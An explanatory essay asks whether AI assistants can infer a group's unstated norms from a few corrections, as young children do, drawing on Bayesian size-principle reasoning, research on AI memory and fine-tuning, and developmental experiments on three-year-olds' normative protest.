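# Can AI systems infer unstated norms from a few corrections, as children do?

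## Norms, corrections and how far a rule reaches

Norm learning is how a newcomer to a group finds out what the group considers right and wrong. Adults rarely recite the rules of a household or an office, so newcomers mostly infer them from how people react when someone breaks one. Developmental psychologists have long studied how children do this, and computer scientists have more recently begun to study the same question in language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants now draft emails and edit code, and their users often correct them. Each correction addresses one case, and it is hard to tell which other cases it should apply to.

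### One struck-out greeting

Suppose an AI assistant drafts 100 messages a week for an office, 20 to clients and 80 to colleagues. One of the client messages opens with "Hi Sam!" The supervisor strikes out the greeting without giving a reason and sends the message. At least four rules fit this correction, and they lead to different drafts the following week.

| Rule the assistant might infer | Greetings to other clients | Greetings to colleagues | Rest of the message |
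|---|---|---|---|
| No informal greetings to Sam | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| No informal greetings to any client | Formal | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| No informal greetings to anyone | Formal | Formal | Unchanged |
| No informality at all | Formal | Formal | No jokes, contractions or emoji |

The rule about Sam applies to a handful of messages at most, the rule about clients applies to 20, and the rule about everyone applies to all 100. A general ban on informality also applies to all 100, but it changes the body and the sign-off as well as the first line. The problem may also have been the exclamation mark, or a cheerful tone when Sam had just made a complaint.

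People often make edits like this. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMail*, watched eight regular email users write with AI tools. One complained that the models always open with "I hope this message finds you well". This user replaced the line every time and wished the tool would remember. That edit seems to apply to every email the user writes. Other edits depend on the recipient, and the system Yao and colleagues built lets users save separate writing strategies for different people and situations.

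*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that drafts outreach emails and includes an example that is harder to interpret. A user changes "Best regards," to "Thanks," in a first email to someone called Jack about available dates. The system instructs a model to summarise such edits together with their circumstances, so the summary mentions Jack, the stage of the work and the topic. Any of these might explain the change, or none might.

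### What makes something a norm

Here, a norm is a shared standard of what one ought or ought not to do in a given context. In *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, a review of the developmental research, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) describe four features of norms.

- A norm sets a standard of correctness, an ideal against which one can compare an actual greeting and find it wrong.
- It has normative force. It gives people a reason to act, which is different from coercion, and it makes sense only where they could have done otherwise.
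- It has generality, meaning that it applies to any relevant person in equivalent circumstances. If "Hi Sam!" is wrong from the assistant, it is wrong from the new sales hire too.
- It is relative to context. Using your hand is fine in handball and a foul in football.

Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that a norm can be both general and relative to context. It can hold for everyone within one category of situations and not apply outside it. This combination causes the trouble with the greeting. The strike-out is evidence that some norm holds generally within some context, but it doesn't show where that context ends.

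In everyday English, "norm" also means whatever is usual, as when it is the norm to go to the bakery on Saturday mornings. The two senses differ in who is wrong when an expectation fails. If a weather forecast turns out wrong, the forecaster was mistaken, but if someone jumps a queue, that person is at fault and everyone else still expects people to wait their turn. Observed behaviour often fits either sense. For example, a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward has made a legal chess move without following any rule of chess.

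This matters for language models because they first learn to predict text. A model with access to years of an office's mail could predict that messages to clients begin with "Dear", but this would not be evidence that anyone objects to "Hi", since the past writers may just have had the habit.

Many norms are also local to one group or organisation, and nobody could work them out from general knowledge. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives greeting rituals and dress codes as examples of arbitrary norms that groups enforce although nothing material depends on them. Someone who knows that people tend to be more formal with clients still can't tell from that what the norm is in a particular office.

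Norms also differ from preferences, and much of the AI research on corrections is about a single user's preferences. If the supervisor merely dislikes "Hi", the assistant should avoid it only in the supervisor's own mail. Studies of preferences are still useful, since a model can apply a preference too widely, just as it can a norm. But they are weaker evidence on whether a model can infer what a group enforces.

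### Corrections and sanctions

A correction is a signal that a particular action was wrong, with or without a statement of the rule it broke. Corrections vary in how much they convey. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that trains an assistant on its users' replies, separates evaluative signals from directive ones. A user who asks the same question again gives a purely evaluative signal, which shows only dissatisfaction. The reply "you should have checked the file first" is both evaluative and directive, because it also explains what to do instead. The supervisor's strike-out falls between these two examples, since it shows which words were wrong but not what should replace them.

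A directive correction often tells a learner what to do but not when to do it. An assistant told to check a file first, for example, may not know whether to check every file or only files that someone else may have edited.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to capture both in *TellOnce*. Their software turns users' corrections into lasting rules for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. For each correction, it tries to extract the requested behaviour and its scope, conditions and exceptions. If the scope stays unclear, the correction does not become an active rule. Under that policy, the greeting would probably be unchanged next week. This is defensible, but the supervisor would have to strike out the same words again.

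A sanction is a social penalty for breaking a norm, such as disapproval or exclusion. Sanctions tend to carry even less information than corrections. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and withdrawal of cooperation among the usual forms, and note that online communities often remove or ignore a post without explaining why. If the supervisor had let "Hi Sam!" through and Sam had stopped replying, the cause might have been the greeting or the price quoted in the second paragraph. The strike-out at least shows which words the supervisor objected to. Some reactions are both correction and sanction, as when a supervisor crosses out the greeting with visible irritation.

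### Scope, and the two ways to miss it

The scope of a norm is the set of people, situations and actions it applies to. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the instruction "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which mentions a person (the boss), a situation (drafting emails) and an action (using emojis), but leaves unclear what to do about an email to the whole team, including the boss.

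To study such boundaries, Stephan and colleagues sort requests by how they relate to a piece of feedback. If the feedback is that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code alone, a request to write a basic queue in Python is in scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is clearly out of scope. The informative cases are what they call near-scope requests, which resemble the feedback on the surface but should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. One of their examples asks which language, Python or Julia, is more popular for a certain kind of work. In the greeting example, if the true norm covers all clients, a message to a colleague about a client is near-scope. Reasonable people will differ on some cases, such as a former client or a client copied in on an internal thread.

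Overgeneralisation means applying a norm outside its scope, and undergeneralisation means failing to apply it to new cases within its scope. Both errors arise when the evidence fits a narrow rule, which covers only the kind of case seen so far, as well as a broader one. Suppose the office's norm is about clients. An assistant that infers "no informal greetings to Sam" undergeneralises and keeps annoying the other clients. If it infers "no informal greetings to anyone", it overgeneralises and makes 80 messages to colleagues stiff.

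Undergeneralising is more likely to be noticed than overgeneralising, because the assistant will soon write "Hi Priya!" to another client and the supervisor will strike that out too. An assistant that overgeneralises writes the same client messages as one that got the rule right, so a supervisor who reviews only client mail would never see the mistake. A colleague would have to find the new tone odd and mention it.

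A rule can remain valid but be the wrong one to act on in a particular situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) includes test questions built around this distinction. In one, the assistant knows that a user insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand. The user is now at a market stall, wants advice on what to get, and can afford only the coffee from the self-serve urn. The useful answer is to get the urn coffee, even though the user's preference hasn't changed. Likewise, "Dear Mr Hall" would look absurd in a live chat where Sam Hall and the office exchange a line every few seconds, even if Sam still expects formality in email. Learning a norm's scope therefore includes learning when other things matter more.

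### Where a model can hold a correction

A person who accepts a correction remembers it, but a language model could hold it in three places: the current context, stored memory or the weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI agents, makes the same division in more technical terms.

The context is all the text the model processes before its next reply, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. If the strike-out is in the context, the model can respond to it without any change to the model itself. Researchers call this in-context learning. The context also holds the fullest evidence, because it still includes the recipient, the deleted words and the rest of the message. But the context is temporary. Each session of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code begins with a fresh one, according to its documentation, *How Claude remembers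 your project*.

Stored memory consists of notes or rules that a system saves from earlier conversations and supplies to the model in later ones. In Claude Code, people can write instruction files, and the model also keeps its own notes on the corrections it receives. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT also stores details about its users. The system adds a stored note to the context as text at the start of a later session, but the model may still fail to act on it. Anthropic warns that Claude treats such notes as context, not as enforced rules.

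To save a correction as a note, someone has to put it into words, and the wording determines how widely the rule applies. "Use formal greetings" and "use formal greetings with Sam" are both fair summaries of the strike-out. If the system keeps only the summary, nothing in later sessions will show that its scope was a guess. Where the note is stored also affects its scope. Claude Code has separate places for instructions that apply to a whole organisation, to one user across all projects, to everyone on one project, or to one user on one project. Notes the model writes for itself belong to a single code repository, roughly one project's folder. A greeting rule learned in one project would be missing in the next, while the same rule in the organisation-wide file would apply to everybody's mail.

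A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Fine-tuning is further training that changes them. Wang and colleagues fine-tune a model continuously, using the replies that people send in the course of ordinary work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, fine-tunes its coding model Composer on feedback pooled from many users and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

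Pooling suits lessons that most users would agree on. A greeting norm from one firm would more likely be averaged out or, worse, appear in the mail of firms that didn't ask for it. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would help.

A bad note is also much easier to fix than a bad change to the weights. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning to Remember*, that people can inspect, revise and delete what a system stores outside the model. Changes inside the model are harder to locate, and undoing one may take more training. A supervisor who finds "use formal greetings with everyone" in a file can narrow the rule by adding two words, but the weights contain no such sentence to edit.

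### What "as children do" would require

The comparison with children bundles together four abilities, and a model could have some of them without the others.

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* reports that three-year-olds can infer a norm from a single action that nobody has presented as a rule. To test whether a model can also learn from few cases, researchers can give it one correction, then two, then five, and see when its behaviour changes on new messages. A change after few corrections means little by itself, because an assistant that turned every correction into a universal ban would need only one.

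So a test also has to measure whether the learner can find a rule's limits when nobody states them. It needs new cases on both sides of those limits, including other clients, colleagues, and some of the hard-to-classify messages near the boundary. Children are a questionable standard for this. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe children's "promiscuous normativity", a readiness to assume that norms exist on very thin evidence. A model could resemble children by making the same mistakes, so measuring how childlike it is doesn't establish how often it is right, or the reverse.

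An assistant also has to tell norms from personal habits. Suppose the supervisor also signs off with "Cheers" and never uses capital letters, though nobody in the office requires either. An assistant that adopted both habits would be over-imitating, which means copying actions that neither the goal nor the norm calls for. Wynn and colleagues treat this distinction as central to normative competence, their term for the ability to find out from interaction which norms a group enforces and to act on them. What happens to people who do otherwise is better evidence of a norm than frequency, since a habit can be just as regular. Children over-imitate too, but selectively, and they often drop the unnecessary steps when the aim is efficiency.

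The remaining ability is narrowing a rule when the evidence calls for it. Suppose the assistant has started writing formally to everyone, and the supervisor changes "Dear Ms Ortiz" back to "Hi Ana" in a note to a colleague. The assistant should then keep the rule for clients but drop it for colleagues. If the supervisor only let an informal note to a colleague pass without comment, the evidence would be weaker, because the supervisor may not have read it.

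How hard it is to narrow a rule will depend partly on where the model holds the correction. If both edits are in the context, the model can compare them. If the correction is in a stored note, the system has to rewrite the note and decide whether the new edit refines the old rule or cancels it. Zhou and colleagues let later feedback revise a rule, but their system deletes an existing requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back. If the correction is in the weights, the second edit means more training, which could also weaken the rule for clients. An assistant that goes back to "Hi Sam!" after the "Hi Ana" edit has lost the original correction.

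## How a few corrections can point to one rule

A single strike-out fits several rules, some better than others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, quantifies that difference. Psychologists have used it to explain how people learn a word's meaning from a few examples and, more recently, how they learn norms.

### From candidate rules to probabilities

The calculation starts with a list of candidate rules. Consider two: a narrow rule against informal greetings to clients and a broad rule against informal greetings to anyone. Suppose the assistant sends 100 messages a week, 20 of them to clients, and opens every one with "Hi". Then 20 messages break the narrow rule and all 100 break the broad one.

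Each rule gets a prior probability, which is how plausible the assistant considers it before seeing any corrections. If the assistant has no reason to favour either rule, each gets 1/2.

The likelihood is the probability of this correction if a given rule were the true one. Suppose the supervisor looks through all the mail and corrects one violation at random. Under the narrow rule there are 20 violations, so the chance of correcting the message to Sam is 1/20. Under the broad rule there are 100, so the chance is 1/100.

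To get the posterior probability, which is the learner's revised belief, multiply each rule's prior by its likelihood and divide by the total for all the candidates:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) ÷ [sum of P(D | h′) × P(h′) over all candidate rules h′]

Here h is a rule and D is the set of corrections so far. The broad rule scores 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200, and the narrow rule scores 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/40. The broad rule's posterior is therefore 1/200 ÷ (1/200 + 1/40) = 1/6.

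If more corrections arrive, each an independent random pick, their likelihoods multiply. For n corrections that all fall under the rule,

P(D | h) = (1/size(h))^n

where size(h) is the number of cases the rule covers. If even one corrected message falls outside the rule, the likelihood is zero. When every correction lands on a client message, the broad rule's probability drops to 1/26 after two corrections and 1/626 after four.

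Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle. Among the rules that fit the examples, the narrowest becomes more probable with each new example, and its advantage grows exponentially. The broad rule also fits all four corrections, but if it were true, four-fifths of the violations would be in messages to colleagues, and it would be a "suspicious coincidence" if four violations picked at random included none of those.

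May (2023) explains the same reasoning with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend owns dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one out of sight and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

People seem to notice coincidences of this kind. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults objects with made-up names such as "fep" and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the adults extended the word to 76% of the items in the same everyday category, such as other dogs. After three Dalmatians, they extended it to 16%, although nothing they had seen ruled out the wider meaning. After three dogs of different breeds, they extended it to 91%.

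### What the supervisor reads

The figure of 1/626 depends on the supervisor reading all 100 messages. If the supervisor reads only client mail, every correction will land on a client message whichever rule is true. The chance of landing on any particular client message is then 1/20 under both rules, so the corrections don't change the odds. The table gives the probability of the broad rule in each case.

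| Corrections, all on client messages | Supervisor reads all the mail | Supervisor reads only client mail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/26 | 1/2 |
| Four | 1/626 | 1/2 |

The corrections are the same in both columns, but the supervisor's silence about messages to colleagues is evidence in only one. A supervisor who reads everything has had many chances to object to "Hi" in those messages, so the silence is evidence that it's fine, while a supervisor who never opens them has had no chance to object.

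An assistant often won't know which kind of supervisor it has. If it considers both kinds equally likely, the probability of the broad rule falls to about 1/3 after four corrections, and no number of further client corrections can bring it below that. A supervisor who reads only client mail would also produce a long run of client corrections. The assistant could therefore learn more by asking what the supervisor reads than from another ten strike-outs.

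The size principle holds only under strong sampling, in which examples come at random from the cases the rule covers. Under weak sampling, something else decides which cases come up, and the learner finds out only whether each one fits. Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people are sensitive to the difference. In one condition, an experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, the experimenter named the first object and the learner chose two more, and children won a sticker if both were feps. Both groups saw essentially the same evidence, but preschoolers and adults kept the word to the narrow category when the experimenter had chosen the objects and extended it more widely when they had chosen for themselves.

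Other research suggests that people follow the size principle less reliably than this. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, studied how people decide whether a property of some things extends to others. Participants followed the principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit, but even then not consistently.

Corrections are also stronger evidence for a rule when they are independent of each other. Xu and Tenenbaum found that four-year-olds narrowed a word's meaning after seeing three similar objects named once each, but not after seeing one object named three times. Likewise, if the assistant pastes the same opening into four messages in one thread with Sam, and the supervisor strikes out all four, the evidence is closer to that of one correction than of four.

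A counterexample is far stronger evidence than any of this. In Xu and Tenenbaum's framework, one negative example has zero likelihood under every hypothesis that includes it. If the supervisor changed a colleague's "Dear Ms Ortiz" back to "Hi Ana", that would therefore rule out the broad rule, regardless of which mail the supervisor reads. In a real office, a cautious learner would keep the likelihood above zero, since Ana might be an old friend or the supervisor might have made a mistake. The likelihood also changes if the supervisor chooses which messages to correct in order to teach.

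### Why the learner needs a prior

The size principle favours the smallest rule that fits, which is often narrower than the rule the user had in mind. A third candidate might be "no informal greetings to Sam", where Sam receives two of the 20 client messages. With equal priors, one correction to a message to Sam gives this rule a probability of 50/56, or 89%. The rule about clients gets 9% and the rule about everyone gets 2%. The probability that "Hi Priya!" would also be wrong is the sum for the two broader rules, only 11%, so the assistant will probably undergeneralise.

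The problem gets worse if the learner considers every possible rule. One such rule forbids informal greetings only in the four messages the supervisor has already corrected. Its likelihood is (1/4)^4, or 1/256, which is 625 times the likelihood of the rule about clients. With 100 messages, there are about 10^30 possible rules, one for each set of messages a rule could cover. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gave all such sets equal priors, the best hypothesis would always be "a hypothesis that calls for no generalization at all!"

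So a learner can generalise only if it gives almost all of those sets a prior probability at or near zero. Xu and Tenenbaum's model does this by considering only the categories in a tree of kinds, where Dalmatians are a kind of dog and dogs are a kind of animal. An office assistant might consider only rules about recognisable groups of people and types of message.

Even with a short list of sensible rules, the learner needs a prior that favours the broader ones. Otherwise it will always choose the narrowest rule that fits the evidence. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) applies the same formula to rules that might bind one social group or everybody. When four violations all come from a group that makes up 20% of the population, equal priors leave the broad rule almost no chance, with the same numbers as in the greeting example. Adults and children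 in the paper's experiments inferred the broad rule far more often than equal priors would predict, which suggests that they expected rules to apply widely.

Suppose the assistant also starts with such an expectation and gives the broad rule a prior probability of 90%. If the supervisor reads all the mail, the broad rule's probability falls to 64% after one correction to a client email, 26% after two and 1.4% after four. The prior therefore matters most when corrections are few. But if the supervisor reads only client mail, the probability stays at 90% however many corrections the assistant receives, so how it writes to colleagues would depend on its prior alone.

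### Where the prior comes from

Xu and Tenenbaum write that priors "may be innate or acquired", and the formula works the same way in both cases. But philosophers and psychologists have argued at length over which is true of priors about moral rules.

Moral nativists hold that people are born with much of what they need to make moral judgments. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, argue that every human has a moral faculty that produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. They model this argument on Noam Chomsky's work on language. *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010), by Susan Dwyer, Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser, presents the hypothesis that a small set of implicit rules and structures underlies people's apparently unlimited capacity for moral judgment.

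The main argument for nativism is the poverty of the stimulus, the claim that children end up knowing more than their experience could have taught them. The nativist John Mikhail points to the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means differently from harm that is only a foreseen side effect. People's judgments follow this distinction, although hardly anyone teaches it to children. Parents typically give moral instruction by saying "no!" or "don't!". Nativists conclude that the distinction must be innate.

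Rational-learning theorists agree that nobody states these distinctions explicitly, but they think there is enough evidence to support them. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), proposes that the size principle, which researchers had already used to explain word learning, can also explain how people draw subtle moral distinctions. The philosopher Shaun Nichols develops the account in *Rational Rules* (2021).

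The difference between doing and allowing illustrates the argument. A child who hears "don't break promises" might infer a rule against breaking promises, or a wider rule that also forbids letting other people break theirs. The child's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises, so the first rule is narrower. If the wider rule were true, adults would sometimes scold children for failing to stop someone else from breaking a promise. They seldom do, so the size principle supports the narrower rule. May explains that Nichols treats double effect the same way, because the harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee.

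However, people reach the narrow rule faster than this argument alone would suggest. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an earlier finding that participants needed only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome to infer a rule that forbids causing it but not allowing it. People seem to expect such rules in advance. This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that it is an overhypothesis, a generalisation about what rules tend to be like. Most of the rules people learn forbid doing things, so they come to expect the next rule to do the same. An assistant could acquire a similar prior by working for ten offices where the greeting rule applied only to clients.

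This expectation favours rules that forbid fewer acts, whereas the one that Partington and colleagues found favours rules that bind more people. The two don't conflict, so a learner can hold both.

The two camps also disagree about why people tend to assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed. Mikhail treats this assumption as part of an innate moral grammar, while Nichols argues that children could learn it from the way teachers choose their examples.

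Overhypotheses don't fully settle the matter, because a learner needs some prior to learn its first few rules. The size principle doesn't supply candidate rules either; it only ranks them. An assistant with no concept of a client can't consider a rule about clients, and a nativist could say the same of a child with no concept of a side effect. A rational-learning theorist could reply that children need that concept to understand actions in general, so having it isn't evidence of a specifically moral faculty.

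May, who is broadly sympathetic to Nichols, adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and unanswered emails. A theory of moral learning has to explain how people learn the wide rules that cover these cases as well as the narrow ones. He also suggests that an AI system's failure to learn moral rules under the conditions children face might count against Nichols's account. Today's language models are a poor test of this because they have read far more than any child, including much moral argument, so their successes can't show that a child's evidence is enough.

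### Learning a norm by watching

Newcomers learn from what others do as well as from corrections. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that infer norms from observation alone.

The agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some norms are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a space with apples in someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a rule that a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps when more than 30% of it is dirty. A newcomer starts with 68 candidate norms and gives each a low prior probability.

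It also starts by assuming that everyone else shares one set of norms and mostly follows it while pursuing their own interests. Behaviour that goes against self-interest may therefore point to a norm, as when an agent walks around a patch of apples it could have eaten.

For each candidate norm, the newcomer works out what the others would plan to do if that norm held, and so how probable their actual moves were. It then updates its belief:

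new belief in the norm ∝ P(observed actions | the norm) × old belief in the norm

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule again, but the likelihood now comes from a model of what the agents want instead of a count of the cases a rule covers. Breaking a norm lowers an action's value, which makes agents less likely to choose it. A violation therefore counts against the norm, and compliance counts in its favour, especially when the agent would otherwise have preferred another action. In an office, a colleague who looks up a client's surname and title when "Hi" would have been quicker gives better evidence of a norm than one whose email template begins with "Dear".

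Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one newcomer among three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error need millions. But it also accepted many norms that didn't exist. As it observed more, the share of real norms it had accepted rose on average from 25% a quarter of the way through to 83% at the end, while the share of its accepted norms that were real fell from 47% to 32%.

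Some of the false norms came from accidents of the environment. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so newcomers never saw anyone move about while it was more than 55% dirty, and they inferred that doing so was banned. Others came from updating each candidate norm separately, a shortcut that keeps the calculation manageable. When two norms overlap, such as one about a river that is 30% dirty and one about a river that is 40% dirty, evidence for one should often make the other unnecessary, but newcomers tended to accept both. An assistant with the same flaw might accept all three rules, about Sam, about clients and about everyone.

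The newcomer also missed a real norm that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but this meant chasing the cleaner, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this obligation was only 0.4, because farmers who tried and failed to pay looked much like farmers who had no obligation to pay.

In another experiment, newcomers replaced old agents as they died. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to die out even when agents lived for 600. The obligations applied to particular roles, so a newcomer could learn each one from at most one or two agents. Every ten steps, agents also resampled which norms they would follow, and they sometimes dropped an obligation halfway through, leaving others with less to observe. For similar reasons, norms that only one person in an office has to follow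 may be hard to learn by watching.

None of these experiments included sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan designed their agents to want to comply with any norm they came to believe existed, so the results concern only how a learner could discover the norms. They note that a sanction would add both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to follow it.

### From a good fit to a real learner

These calculations show what a learner should conclude if certain assumptions hold, but not whether children or language models reason this way. Xu and Tenenbaum say explicitly that their framework describes the problem a learner solves and what a good solution looks like, without specifying the mental processes involved. A child could reach the same answers by a method that takes less computation.

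A close match between a Bayesian model and people's answers is also weaker evidence for the model if the modeller can choose the prior afterwards. Perfors (2014) regards this flexibility as useful because, when people depart from a prediction, researchers can ask whether they have a different prior or a limited memory. But it also means some Bayesian model will fit almost any behaviour. Xu and Tenenbaum guarded against this by building their tree of categories from the adults' ratings of how similar the objects were. However, the adults gave these ratings after the word-learning task, and were asked to judge similarity by the features that had mattered to them in it.

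People's answers also depend on details that the formula leaves out. Lewis and Frank (2018) re-examined the suspicious-coincidence effect after another team's experiments had cast doubt on it. They found the effect whether people saw the examples together or one after another, but it varied with the order of the trials, which the size principle does not account for.

Language models already show some evidence of a gap between theory and behaviour. In *NormGym* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues put current models into simulated communities with hidden norms. The models could sometimes adjust after being sanctioned for their own actions, but they struggled to learn from other agents' behaviour and sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, by contrast, learn entirely from watching others. A language model might do the greeting calculation perfectly when asked, but still not use it when deciding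 how to open the next email.

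## Experiments in which children infer a norm from one action

A learner that has seen only one case must rely heavily on its prior expectations, and young children seem to have strong ones. In several experiments, three-year-olds watched an adult do something once and then objected when somebody else did it differently. Nobody had corrected the children or told them a rule, so in one respect they had less evidence than an AI assistant that has had one greeting struck out.

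### The protest method

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, measured normative protest, a child's spontaneous objection when someone else acts in what the child takes to be the wrong way. They used this measure because toddlers are too young to interview about rules, and copying an adult is weak evidence that a child has inferred a norm, since the child may copy an action because it looks fun.

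Researchers introduced 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds to Max, a hand puppet. In warm-up tasks, Max made practical mistakes, such as leaving out a tool he needed, so that the children learned that he could make mistakes and that they could step in. Then, while Max was away, an experimenter showed each child two ways to get a building block into a gutter at the end of a foam board. One was to push the block with a wooden bat, and the other was to tilt the board until the block slid in.

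In the experimental condition, the experimenter called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tilting as a slip. In the control condition, the experimenter presented both as equally good and named neither. After the child had taken a turn, Max came back, announced either that he was going to dax or that he was going to show the child something, and then tilted the board.

The researchers then sorted the children's reactions. "No! It does not go like this!" counts as normative language because it appeals to a standard. "Take the stick!" is only a command, and the child may just want to see the stick used.

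Three-year-olds used normative language significantly more often in the experimental condition than in the control condition. Two-year-olds didn't, but when commands also counted as protest, both age groups protested more in the experimental condition. Max did exactly the same thing in both conditions, so a dislike of board-tilting can't explain the difference.

A follow-up with 24 three-year-olds tested whether children apply a game's rule only to someone playing the game. The children first built with blocks as usual. They then learned a game in which a two-coloured block served as a die, and a player could put a block through a hole in a foam wall only if the die showed blue. Max then came in and started building. Children often objected if he had said he would play the game, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. Rakoczy and colleagues found a similar pattern in 24 two-year-olds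 with a simpler game, although these children used commands and no normative language.

Children who had stepped in more often during the warm-up also protested more in the main tasks, with a correlation of 0.46. Some of the silent children may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to mention it, so protest rates could underestimate how many children have inferred a norm.

### Learning without instruction

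Children in the first daxing experiment heard a name for the right action and saw an adult treat the other one as a mistake. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed both cues and tested 64 three-year-olds in four groups of 16.

All four groups of children saw an adult perform the same action. For two of the groups, the adult behaved like a teacher, sitting with the child, using the child's name and making eye contact. For the other two, he was a stranger at a separate table who seemed to be acting for himself. In one group of each pair, he handled the objects as if he knew what they were for, while in the other he looked puzzled and seemed to make up the action on the spot.

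Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the objects, compared with 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Teaching made no difference to how often they protested. This counts against part of natural pedagogy, a theory by the psychologists Csibra and Gergely, which holds that signals such as eye contact lead children to treat what they see as general knowledge.

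Children copied the confident adult more faithfully, and may then have wanted Max to do what they had done. That doesn't seem to fully explain their protests, because even in tasks where they had copied the action in full, they protested 70% of the time after the confident demonstration and 42% after the improvised one.

Even when an adult had apparently just invented the action, children protested in more than a quarter of tasks. The warm-up may have led them to look for mistakes. Schmidt and colleagues also suggested that children may start out as "promiscuous normativists" who assume by default that other people's actions follow norms. To test this, researchers would need to look for actions from which children infer no norm, such as obvious accidents.

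### A stranger and a bag of junk

Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello followed up on the earlier experiments in 2016, in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. They used pieces of rubbish instead of the foam board, which had a gutter and looked as if somebody had made it for a purpose.

Three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take some junk out of a trash bag and do something arbitrary with it. In an example that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, the adult used a piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell forward a little. The adult said and did nothing to suggest that this was the right way to treat a snail shell. The children copied the action anyway, and they protested when a third party later did something else with the same junk.

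In another condition, the adult made it clear that the action was an accident, and the children inferred no norm. They were therefore not just defending whatever they had seen first, and the default assumption seems to cover only deliberate actions.

Children's inferences here are roughly those of a Bayesian learner with a strong prior. An accident is about as likely whether or not a norm exists, so it provides almost no evidence of one. A deliberate action with no visible purpose needs some explanation, and a learner who expects most adult behaviour to follow norms can explain it as "how people do it". A single example provides little evidence through the size principle, so nearly all of the learner's confidence has to come from that expectation.

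The children's expectation was wrong in this experiment, because no norm about snail shells existed. Schmidt and Rakoczy nevertheless think the tendency may help children acquire a culture's many practices quickly, and they suggest it could also explain over-imitation. Whether it helps overall depends on how often deliberate actions follow norms and how much harm a false alarm does. A toddler who wrongly objects to a puppet loses little, but an AI office assistant would cause more trouble if it read one email from a colleague and treated every deliberate choice in it as binding. The junk experiment can't show how accurately children infer norms, because it contained no real norms for them to get right.

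The experiment also tested only one part of the rule's scope. The children extended the rule from one person to another, with the same objects in front of them. In the office, this is like inferring that if the assistant shouldn't write "Hi Sam!", the new sales hire shouldn't either. It is harder for the assistant to infer whether the rule applies to other recipients. The closest test with children would be whether they expected a different shell in a different room to be treated the same way.

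Three-year-olds don't always apply a norm to everyone. In a 2012 experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, they objected to moral violations by anyone but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group.

### How long an inferred norm lasts

If children infer norms this readily, they also need a way to drop the wrong ones. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues tested how much contrary evidence children need to do so in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (2015).

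In one experiment, 48 three-year-olds saw an adult perform a new action, such as using a hook to lift a jingle bell into a can. The adult either demonstrated it for the child or did it alone at another table. Five puppets then took turns, and none used the adult's method. Each turn gave the child more evidence that people don't do it the adult's way.

Children in the two groups reacted alike to the first puppet, which fits the 2011 finding that teaching isn't necessary. With the second puppet, children who had received a demonstration used normative language in an average of 0.42 of their two tasks, compared with 0.13 for children who had only looked on. Other kinds of protest hardly differed (0.58 and 0.54), and from the third puppet onwards the groups were again statistically indistinguishable. Butler and colleagues conclude that teaching affects how strongly a child holds a norm, and so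 how much it takes for the child to give it up, but not whether the child infers one.

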